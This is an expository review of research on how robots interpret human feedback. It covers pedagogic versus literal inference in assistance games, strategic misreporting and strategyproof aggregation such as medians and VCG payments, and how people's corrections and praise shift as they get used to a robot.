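The best evidence for pedagogic robots comes from simulations in which the person is in fact teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who wants to make soup with a robot that expects to make salad. The person waits for a turn instead of chopping spinach. A literal robot doesn't infer from this that the person wants soup, but a pedagogic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps with the soup.

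Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one.

| Reliability of the simulated person | Literal person and robot | Pedagogic person and robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

A simulated person who made frequent mistakes (β = 2.5) but taught the robot did about as well as a perfect person who didn't teach. But both the person and the robot differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the robot's interpretation. The simulated people also taught exactly as the robot expected.

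Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when people don't teach. Their pedagogic robots made the right recipe more than 90% of the time with simulated people who taught, even if those people made random errors. With literal people, who didn't teach, the success rate fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if they also made errors.

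It is less certain that people naturally teach robots in this way. Malik and colleagues found encouraging signs in a pilot study, which they call very preliminary. Even a willing teacher can misjudge what the robot will understand. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a red or blue button to request a red or blue object. The opposite code would work just as well as matching the colours if the person and the robot both expected it, even though matching seems obvious. A pedagogic robot therefore needs to know the person's conventions as well as their intention to teach.

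### Working out the best strategy

Assistance games are also hard to solve, because the person's best action depends on the robot's plan, and the robot's plan depends on how it interprets the person's actions. The original method searches over every rule the person might follow, where a rule assigns one action to each possible objective. If the person has four actions and the possible objectives are four recipes, there are 4⁴ = 256 rules. With the robot's own four actions, that makes 1,024 combinations at every step.

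Malik and colleagues reduce this to the robot's four actions. Since the person knows the objective, the robot can directly calculate what the person would do under each recipe, given one of the robot's own plans. In a problem with three recipes and two ingredients, this cut the computing time from over six minutes to about a tenth of a second.

Earlier studies usually had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰. However, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. Faster algorithms also help only if real people follow the strategy computed for them.

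### When a literal robot cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for pedagogic robots, which assume that people are teaching them, even when the robot's model of the person may be wrong. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks. The person wants either a tall shape, with three blocks stacked and one beside them, or a low shape, only two blocks high. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third, and the robot places the last.

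Somebody who wants the low shape has to put their block at the side, while somebody who wants the tall shape can put it at the side or on top. The side therefore suits both objectives, like the pavement in the grass example.

Suppose the robot starts out 70% sure that the person wants the tall shape, but they want the low one. They put their block at the side, and a literal robot calculates

P(low shape) = (0.3 · 1) / (0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.5) = 0.46

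The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top. The person's only alternative was to put their own block on top, which would have ruled out the low shape at once. No move of theirs could have produced the low shape they wanted, even though the calculation assumes they never make mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling. In this game, it prevents the person from getting the low shape whenever the robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the tall one.

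A pedagogic robot assumes that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top to make that clear. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for the low shape, so the person can get either one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where each objective has its own telltale action, a short chain of reasoning is enough to find the best strategy. The robot models a literal person, then a literal robot watching that person, then a person teaching that robot, and it interprets the actions it sees as that teacher's.

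They argue that this makes the robot more responsive to people whether or not its human model is accurate. But people benefit from the extra control only if they use it. Suppose 70% of people want the tall shape. A literal robot always builds it, so it is right 70% of the time. A pedagogic robot is always right with people who teach, but it is right only 65% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side.

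On these numbers, a pedagogic robot is better than a literal one if more than one person in seven teaches, a much lower threshold than the 60% in the grass example. People can also avoid the pedagogic robot's mistakes. It fails only people who want the tall shape, and they can put their block on top next time, whereas everybody who wants the low shape is failed by the literal robot and can do nothing about it.

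The ceiling matters less when the robot can wait for more evidence. If a literal robot is 70% sure that grass is fine, one walk on the pavement lowers that to 54% and a second lowers it to 37%. A literal interpretation is therefore a reasonable default for a robot that collects many demonstrations from untrained people before it acts. A pedagogic interpretation is easier to justify when the robot has to act after a single cue and the user knows how it will interpret that cue.

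### Making the robot easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people to teach a simple robot instead of building one that interprets them in a more sophisticated way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much a literal robot could gain from good teaching. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. An expert who only maximised reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot had significantly lower regret after watching the teacher than after watching the expert.

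The robot was easiest to teach when it assumed that people were fairly reliable but not perfect. If it assumes they are perfect, many different objectives predict exactly the same path, so the teacher cannot show the robot which one is right. A moderate β therefore makes a literal robot easier to teach and also protects it from people's mistakes.

A good teacher also chooses which environments to teach in. Larian and colleagues developed an algorithm that first selects the environments that reveal most about an objective, and then the feedback to give in each one. Robots taught this way had lower regret in new environments than robots that received the same amount of feedback without this selection. The algorithm has to know the objective in advance, so it can't replace a household robot's owner as its teacher, but designers could use it to work out which lessons to recommend.

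## What if people give misleading feedback to get their own way?

Teaching helps a robot only if the person wants it to learn their true preferences. A person who gives strategic feedback instead misleads the robot about their preferences for their own advantage. A teacher may also exaggerate, but does so to help the robot understand what they want.

People have little reason to mislead a robot that serves only them, because it would then serve them worse. They have more reason to do so when the robot's owner has different goals from theirs. For example, a warehouse worker might rate every fast motion as dangerous because a slower robot makes the shift easier.

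The problem also appears when several people share a robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to this case. The robot maximises the sum of everybody's rewards, but each person cares only about their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three people share a delivery robot and want it to pass them at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 metres. Each may report any distance from 0 to 3 metres. If they report honestly and the robot averages their answers, it passes at 1.0 metres. By reporting 3.0 instead, the third person can raise the average to 1.47, close to the distance they want. Getting exactly 1.6 would require a report of 3.4, which is over the limit.

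The others can respond by adjusting their own reports. If all three keep doing this to suit themselves, they end up reporting 0, 0 and 3.0 metres, which again average 1.0. This matches the honest average only by coincidence, because they would give the same reports if the third person wanted 1.2 metres, when the honest average would be 0.87.

If the robot uses the median (the middle report), it passes at 0.8 metres whether the third person reports 1.6 or 3.0. If the third person reported less than 0.8, the robot would only come closer. The first person can't gain either, since a lower report changes nothing and a report above 0.8 moves the robot further away. The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning nobody gains by misreporting.

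*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about ratings. Suppose one person thinks a chatbot's response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others think it deserves 6. If all three answer honestly, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, the first person can lower the average to 4, closer to their own view, but the median stays at 6.

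This guarantee holds only if people want nothing more than to bring the result closer to their ideal. If the third person would rather have the robot at 0.6 metres than at 0.8 because they can reach the tray there, they can report 0.6 and get it. The guarantee also requires the robot to count each person only once. If the third person reports 1.6 from three accounts, the median becomes 1.6.

The main drawback of the median is that it ignores how strongly people care. Suppose the third person is afraid of the robot, so each metre from their ideal distance causes them 5 points of discomfort, compared with 1 point for the others. The total discomfort is 4.2 points at 0.8 metres and only 1.8 points at 1.6 metres, but the median is still 0.8 metres.

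### Gaming comparisons, weights and demonstrations

People still have an incentive to lie when asked for comparisons instead of numbers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on everybody's pooled comparisons can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another.

Suppose a robot can take the corridor, the lobby or the car park, and each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Three people prefer the corridor to the lobby, two prefer the lobby to the corridor, and all five like the car park least. The corridor wins by 8 points to 7. If the two lobby supporters falsely rank the corridor below the car park, the corridor falls to 6 points and the lobby wins.

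A robot could instead estimate each person's weights separately and add them up. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can manipulate this too. In an example adapted from the paper, the corridor scores 0.5 for speed and 0.5 for quiet, while the lobby scores 0.75 for speed and 0 for quiet. One person cares only about speed, with weights (1, 0), and another only about quiet, with weights (0, 1). The weights add up to (1, 1), so the corridor wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first person pretends to dislike quiet and reports (1, −1), the total becomes (1, 0) and the lobby wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

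Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their worst case, that person slightly prefers an option that is nearly worthless to everyone. The option scores highly on a feature nobody cares about, such as the colour of the robot's lights, so the person claims to care enormously about the colour. This works because the others' honest weights are small and together only match the largest weight one person may report. Scaling everybody's weights to the same size would prevent this in a large group, but the speed enthusiast could still win by pretending to dislike quiet.

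Taking the median of each weight also fails to prevent this. Suppose three people have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) for speed and quiet. The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the corridor scores higher than the lobby, by 0.45 to 0.38. But the first person prefers the lobby, by 0.75 to 0.70. If they claim not to care about quiet, the median weight on quiet falls to 0 and the robot picks the lobby. The median fails here because the robot can't choose speed and quiet separately.

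People can use the same tactics when they give demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds misleading demonstrations for a robot that learns from two people's combined examples. In a small grid world, an honest demonstration was best when the two people's preferences overlapped. When their preferences had nothing in common, the algorithm found a misleading demonstration that worked better.

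### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If people may have any preferences, a strategyproof voting rule that can produce three or more outcomes must let one person decide the outcome.

Suppose the dictator's favourite option is worth 1 to them and nothing to two others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to each of the three. The rule picks the favourite, for a total value of 1 instead of 2.97. Limiting the rule to two outcomes avoids a dictator but may exclude the compromise. Choosing at random doesn't remove the worst case. The median avoids the theorem's conclusion in the passing-distance example only because everyone there prefers distances closer to their ideal.

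*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes strategyproof rules as menus. Other people's reports determine which outcomes a person can bring about, and an honest report always gets them the one they like best. With the median, the third person's menu runs from 0.6 to 0.8 metres, and an honest report gets them 0.8. The average gives them a menu from 0.47 to 1.47 metres, but an honest report gets them only 1.0, so they can do better by exaggerating.

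Holding a separate vote on each decision also passes this test, as does picking one person at random and following their preferences. Like the median, a vote treats mild and strong preferences alike. Picking a person at random gives everyone an equal chance, but it can miss a compromise that suits everyone almost perfectly.

### A median that allows for uncertainty

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a person's answers most probable. It works as follows:

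1. The robot estimates each person's weights from that person's comparisons alone, using the Boltzmann-rational model.
2. It works out a range of weights around each estimate that probably contains the weights behind the person's answers. More comparisons make the range narrower.
3. It takes the median for each feature, using every combination of weights within these ranges. The result is a set of possible medians.
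4. It scores each policy using the possible median that makes the policy look worst.
5. It chooses the policy with the best of these worst-case scores.

For example, suppose three people's estimated weights on quiet are 0.2 ± 0.1, 0.5 ± 0.1 and 0.9 ± 0.3. The median could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so the robot uses a weight of 0.4 when it scores a quiet policy. If the third person exaggerates and their estimated weight rises to 5, the median's range doesn't change. The pessimism in step 4 protects the robot from choosing a policy that looks good only because of an estimation error.

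The method works only if the robot can set each feature independently of the others, so it doesn't apply to the choice between the corridor and the lobby. If the robot can do this and the weights are known exactly, it sets each feature as high as possible when the median weight is positive and as low as possible when it is negative. Exaggerating a preference then has no effect, and reporting the opposite preference can only move the feature in the direction the person doesn't want.

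With estimated weights, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can change the sign of a median. The most a person can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κ · √(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the limit. The coverage coefficient κ is small if the comparisons tell the robot enough about every policy it might adopt. Covering only the best policy is not enough, because a lie could push the robot towards any of them.

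Even with honest reports, the median may not serve the group well. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound on the lost reward shrinks as more people take part, so it guarantees little for a family of three. It also relies on the median approaching the average in a large group, which needn't happen if preferences are lopsided. If 60% of people put a weight of −0.1 on quiet and 40% put a weight of 1 on it, the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1, so the robot will be as noisy as it can, however many people it asks.

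### Paying people to be honest

With payments, a system can account for how strongly people care without rewarding exaggeration. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the option with the greatest total benefit and charges each person for the loss they cause to others.

Suppose the robot can pass at either 0.8 or 1.6 metres. The wider pass is worth €5 to the third person but costs the others €2 and €1 in inconvenience. The robot chooses the wider pass because €5 is more than the others' combined €3, and the third person pays that €3. If the wider pass were worth only €2 to them, they could still get it by claiming €5, but they would pay €3 for something worth €2.

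*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) combines these payments with learning from comparisons, so people don't have to name a price. Its algorithm chooses informative comparisons, estimates each person's costs from the answers and then calculates the payments. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons per person.

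They tested this in a simulated electricity market, in which consumers accept less comfortable room temperatures to help balance the grid. After 1,000 comparisons per consumer, a consumer could gain at most 0.22 from the lies tested, measured as payment minus discomfort, if the operator paid the costs it had inferred, and at most 0.03 with VCG payments.

Few people would answer 1,000 questions about a household robot. A family would also need somewhere else to send the €3, because paying it to the other two would give them a reason to exaggerate their inconvenience. And how much people are willing to pay depends on how much money they have, so a rich housemate could outbid a poorer one who is frightened.

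Payments are easier to justify between departments that share a robot and have their own budgets than between individual workers, who shouldn't have to pay to keep a robot at a safe distance.

Other schemes pay people for the answers themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions output agreement, in which people earn money when their answers match. This can encourage careful answers to questions that most people would answer the same way, but someone with an unusual preference would earn more by hiding it.

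### Making people live with their demonstrations

Lying can also harm the liar. In a second paper of the same name, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) suggest learning from demonstrations that have real consequences for the demonstrator. If the third person has to steer the delivery robot 3 metres around everyone during a normal working day, their own parcels will arrive late. Fickinger and colleagues prove that people will be honest if they care enough about these immediate consequences compared with the robot's later behaviour.

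Weaker consequences help too. When three people voted on three options, a third of the possible preferences were ones where a voter could gain by lying. That share fell to a ninth when the vote also gave the voter an immediate reward that mattered as much as the final result.

The protection is weakest for a robot that learns from ten minutes of demonstrations and then works for years, because its later behaviour matters far more than the demonstrations. It doesn't work for comparisons between videos, because people lose nothing by answering falsely.

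### Do people game learning systems?

Most of the evidence that people give misleading feedback to get their own way comes from outside robotics. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Its creators wanted it to talk like an ordinary person, but within a day a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist comments.

People also adapt their feedback in everyday settings. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, asked 750 people to listen to songs on a music player. Those told that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said that in daily life they adjusted their behaviour to influence recommendations. Some ignored songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar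 ones.

These listeners mostly wanted better recommendations for themselves, and nobody else lost out. The experiment shows that people change their feedback based on how they think an algorithm learns, but not that they would deceive a robot at a colleague's expense.

There appears to be no published experiment in which people misreport their preferences to a learning robot to get their own way. Drivers who learn to resist an automated car are a related case, but they change their driving rather than their stated preferences. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), five people tried to snatch objects from a robot's gripper while it learned to hold on to them. They opposed the robot openly and had no preferences to misreport, and one eventually began helping it.

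## How does a person's feedback change as they get used to the robot?

Even people who don't mean to mislead a robot respond to it differently as they get used to it. An owner may leave a robot arm alone on the first day because they aren't sure they are allowed to touch it, and a month later because they know it won't hit the vase. Not intervening therefore means something different on each day, even though the owner's objective hasn't changed.

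A robot that pools feedback from before and after a person gets used to it treats data from different human models as if they came from one. Suppose an arm always carries a mug 5 cm from a laptop, and its owner has thought this too close from the start. As a hesitant beginner, the owner pushes the arm away on 2 of 10 trips. Once used to the arm, the owner pushes it away on 9 of 10. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the log odds of a push equal the reward of the corrected path minus the reward of the original one. The first ten trips alone would suggest that the owner likes the mug close to the laptop, while the last ten give a reward difference of ln 9, or 2.2. Pooling them gives 11 pushes in 20 trips, so the robot infers a difference of only ln(11/9), or 0.2.

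Discarding the feedback from early trips would help this robot, but only because its owner became more willing to intervene. If an owner starts out attentive and grows careless, the feedback from later trips is misleading instead.

### Correcting a competent robot and an incompetent one

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a robot's record of success affects the way people correct it. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 trials of putting a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they chose. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the other half.

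The researchers also varied how easily people could tell where the arm was going. In predictable motion, the arm took an efficient route to the hole. In legible motion, it exaggerated its direction so that an observer could guess the hole early, and in illegible motion, it first headed towards a different hole. Ten people supervised each of the six combinations.

The published results were the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expected. They thought people would trust the competent robot, and therefore step in later and overlook more of its mistakes, but would distrust the incompetent robot and correct it needlessly.

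| Measure | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% | F(1, 54) = 17.4, p < 0.0001 |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% | F(1, 54) = 6.1, p = 0.017 |
| Time before a correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s | p < 0.0001 |
| Time before a correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s | p = 0.002 |
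| Path still to travel at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% | p < 0.0001 |
| Path still to travel at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% | p < 0.0001 |

The differences in the first two rows are about 1.1 and 0.6 standard deviations. People also let the incompetent robot's motion diverge further from the correct goal before they stepped in (p = 0.0015 for legible motion and 0.0055 for predictable motion). Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed.

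Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The tests of timing and divergence treat about 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent, so their p-values are probably too small. The tests in the first two rows avoid this problem by using one figure per person.

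The study also tested the assumption that people trade off precision against physical effort when they correct a robot. Corrections that took more effort tended to be more precise, but the relationship was weak. With the incompetent robot, it was weaker for legible than for predictable motion (p = 0.0075).

Participants believed the robot was learning from them and they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed fixed plans and everyone received the full payment. Since the robot never improved, any change during the session had to come from the participants. They missed more corrections in the first half than in the second (p = 0.0095), which is direct evidence that feedback changes with familiarity.

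### How much does silence reveal?

The published percentages are inconsistent with each other. The incompetent robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes for each person. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about 5 failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so about 26% of the uncorrected trials were failures. The paper reports 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%.

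The figures roughly fit if the two groups' labels are swapped. People would then have missed more of the competent robot's mistakes and corrected the incompetent robot needlessly, as Wang and colleagues originally predicted. So the direction of the effect on missed and needless corrections is uncertain, and we can't tell from this check whether the timing results have the same problem.

The doubt matters for robots that treat silence as approval. Wang and colleagues advise designers to rely less on the absence of a correction when the robot is highly competent. They base this advice on the 7.1% figure, so the advice could be wrong if the labels are wrong.

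A safer conclusion is that silence is stronger evidence of a correct motion for one robot than for the other. According to the published rates, people left alone 98% of the incompetent robot's successes and 11.3% of its failures, so silence multiplies the odds that its motion was right by 98 / 11.3, or about 9. For the competent robot, the rates are 90.2% and 2.8%, and the factor is about 32. Swapping the labels would swap the two factors, but one would still be almost four times the other.

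A robot needs to estimate this factor for the person it is working with and update the estimate as that person gains experience. If it treats silence as certain approval, every missed correction will teach it that a failure was a success. Wang and colleagues consider a missed correction more harmful than an unnecessary one, which still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task.

A robot that learns from its motion just before a correction has to make an assumption about when people step in, but that timing may depend on how well the robot has performed so far. Wang and colleagues recommend learning mainly from the correction itself and giving the motion before it less weight, particularly when the robot is incompetent.

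### Why praise fades

People also adjust their ratings to what they expect of the robot. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) calls feedback policy-dependent if it varies with the learner's current policy. Most earlier methods assumed that a good action would get the same praise whether the learner was a beginner or an expert.

They tested this assumption online by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, participants moved a slider between punishment and reward, which the researchers recorded as a score from −50 to 50.

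Participants learned at the start that their dog was bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score for the first step of the detour | Median score |
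|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised the step only when it was an improvement. The scores for the bad dog differed significantly from those for each of the other two dogs (p < 0.01 for each), and the scores for those two didn't differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but tiredness could explain that. Here every participant had watched the dog for the same amount of time, so tiredness can't explain why identical steps received opposite scores.

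### Treating feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onward. The advantage is therefore positive if the action is better than the robot's usual behaviour.

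Suppose a robot can carry a mug over a laptop (0 points), past it at a moderate distance (4 points) or well clear of it (10 points). While the robot nearly always goes over the laptop, its average score V is about 0, so the moderate path has an advantage of 4 and a sensible trainer would praise it. Once the robot nearly always keeps well clear, V is about 10, so the same path has an advantage of −6 and the trainer would criticise it.

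The formula also explains why praise for the best path fades as the robot takes it more often. If the robot keeps well clear of the laptop half the time and goes over it the other half, V is 5 and the best path has an advantage of 5. The advantage falls to 1 when the robot keeps well clear 90% of the time, and to 0 when it always does. A robot that treats these scores as rewards will estimate that the best path is getting worse.

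The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but people gave it a clearly negative score. The formula also predicts the lowest score for the good dog, because only its behaviour got worse, but the results don't show that. People may also punish a learner for failing to improve.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this model. When a person gives feedback f on an action, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

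θ_new = θ + α · f · ∇ ln π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks that action, and α is the learning rate. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The trainer can't see the policy, so they have to estimate it by watching the robot.

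TAMER, an older method, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of an action's fixed value. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can go wrong on a TurtleBot, a wheeled robot. Using many rapid rewards, they taught it to stay still when it saw a ball and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

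Using COACH, a trainer also taught the TurtleBot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that combined skills. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how the method worked, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method would work for other people.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to learn directly from images in Minecraft. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges when feedback equals the advantage. Both use the 2017 work's account of how people give feedback. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accepts this account when the feedback is a rating but does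 not treat it as established for other kinds of feedback.

COACH improves a policy without inferring an objective, but its human model is useful to a robot that does infer one. Such a robot would have to record how it was behaving when it received each piece of feedback. It would then treat praise for the moderate path as evidence that this path is better than going over the laptop, but not that it is the best one. The regret model of comparisons instead measures behaviour against the best available decisions, which stay the same as the robot improves.

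### Showing people what the robot has learned

If people adapt their feedback to what they think the robot knows, designers can help by making that belief more accurate. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways to do this. A robot can communicate implicitly, through its ordinary motions and questions, or explicitly, by displaying information, such as highlighting the places it has learned to reach.

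Users in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) found the robot's questions random and misleading when it chose them only for information gain. But a robot that chose questions only to reveal what it knew learned as slowly as one that asked at random. Combining the two criteria let the robot learn as quickly as it did with information gain alone, and helped participants recognise what it was still unsure about and when it was ready to use.

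For example, a robot that has learned to avoid the laptop but not how high to carry the mug could ask the person to choose between two paths that avoid the laptop but differ clearly in height. The robot learns from the answer which height the person prefers, and the person can see from the question that they no longer need to teach it about the laptop.

Losey describes a more general way to choose signals, which maximises the information that the person's next action u carries about the robot's learned parameters θ:

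I(u; θ | x) = H(u | x) − H(u | x, θ)

Here x is the current state and H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be unsure about gripping a mug or about pouring from it. The information is one bit if the robot's signal always leads the person to teach the part it is unsure about, and zero if the person still picks a part at random. But it would also be one bit if the person misread the signal and always taught the part the robot already knew, so a high value doesn't guarantee useful teaching.

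In one system from Losey's group, air-filled pads wrap around the robot's arm where people hold it. The robot trains several policies on the same demonstrations and compares the actions they output. The pads inflate when these actions differ, so a person guiding the arm can feel that the robot is uncertain without looking away from the task.

One study reviewed by Habibian and colleagues found that telling people when, where and how to give demonstrations reduced their mental burden and focused their teaching. In another, a team used an augmented-reality display that showed what the robot had learned and a wristband that vibrated when the robot needed help. The team performed better with both devices than with either alone. Other studies in the review link this kind of communication to greater trust, though they define and measure trust in different ways.

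Detailed displays can improve people's understanding but increase their mental workload, and badly designed combinations of signals can confuse people and reduce their trust. Losey adds that communication isn't worthwhile if it can hardly improve performance or if people struggle to understand it. Habibian and colleagues point out that when a robot needs less feedback, people have fewer chances to see what the robot has learned.

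Even with these signals, the robot needs a model of the person that can change. A person who feels the pads inflate will teach differently from one who doesn't, so the robot has to account for its own signals when it interprets the feedback. The signals are meant to make changes in a person's teaching easier to predict.

### When teachers expect the robot to learn

The timing of learning also affects what people think a robot knows. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, propose a scale of how closely a robot's learning follows the teaching. It has four main levels:

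- **No coupling:** the robot does not learn from the interaction.
- **Singular coupling:** it learns once, after the teaching has ended.
- **Iterative coupling:** it learns at intervals, for example after each part of a task.
- **Step coupling:** it learns continuously.

Hybrid levels cover robots that combine these processes. The scale classifies systems and makes no numerical predictions. Dallas and colleagues applied it to 20 published papers without recruiting their own participants. They placed each system on the scale twice, once for how it learned and once for how it would have seemed to the teacher.

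In several systems, people's feedback could not affect what the robot did later, but its scripted movements or gaze made it seem to be learning. People responded by changing their demonstrations, exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing. The robot in Wang and colleagues' study also belongs in this group, since participants believed it was learning from them.

The illusion that a robot is learning can sometimes improve the data people give it. In one study, the robot moved to a new position between demonstrations but learned nothing until the session ended. People who taught this robot placed more importance on varied examples, and produced more varied data, than people whose robot stayed still. But people may stop teaching a robot too soon if they believe it has already learned something.

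Dallas and colleagues argue that teaching tends to become repetitive when people can't see what the robot has learned, and that having the robot learn during the session reduces this. The 20 papers also differed in their tasks and algorithms, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing. In one paper, a robot with some prior training did better with the same teaching, which suggests that more varied data can help even if the timing doesn't change. None of the systems had true step coupling.

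### A simulation of mutual adaptation

Balzan, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation*, studied what happens when teacher and student both adapt, using only simulated teachers and students. In each of 100 runs, a teacher helped three groups of 30 students identify a series of concepts from 15 yes-or-no features. Each student couldn't observe five of the features, and the teacher didn't know which five, much as a robot's owner may not know that the robot can't see transparent glass.

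An adaptive teacher gradually learned which features each group could observe. In some versions, students could also ask about features. The table shows the results after the teacher had taught 40 concepts. A step is one piece of information given to the group. The last column counts only groups in which every student identified the concept.

| Method | Students who identified the concept | Groups in which everyone did | Average steps |
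|---|---|---|---|
| Students ask, teacher answers | 100% | 300 of 300 | 10.1 |
| Teacher chooses, without adapting | 81% | 72 of 300 | 8.6 |
| Both take turns, without adapting | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.7 |
| Teacher chooses and adapts | 91% | 40 of 300 | 6.1 |
| Teacher adapts and students ask | 100% | 300 of 300 | 9.1 |

Combining adaptive teaching with questions took 10.0 steps when the teacher had no experience, 8.8 after 20 concepts and 9.1 after 40, so the benefit of experience was modest and appeared early. A teacher who announced every feature in order, without asking questions, also succeeded with all the students, but took about 4.6 more steps on average than the combination.

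When students asked no questions, the teacher adapted to the most common type of student in each group and neglected the others. As the teacher gained experience, the share of students who identified the concept rose from 81% to 91%, but the number of groups in which every student did so fell from 102 to 40. After 40 concepts, 99% of the most common type succeeded, compared with 14% of the others. Someone who has grown used to one robot could similarly neglect what a different robot needs, unless that robot asks questions.

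Balzan and colleagues describe the model as a proof of concept. Their simulated teachers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, always answer truthfully and never get tired. The results show how mutual adaptation could help, but not how much real owners and robots would adapt to each other.

### Longer use and real learning

None of the experiments with people described here followed the same person and robot for weeks. Wang and colleagues' participants supervised one robot for 64 trials in a single session, and MacGlashan and colleagues' participants trained their dog for three rounds. These studies can show how people respond to a robot's reputation or recent behaviour, but not what they do once they are used to the robot.

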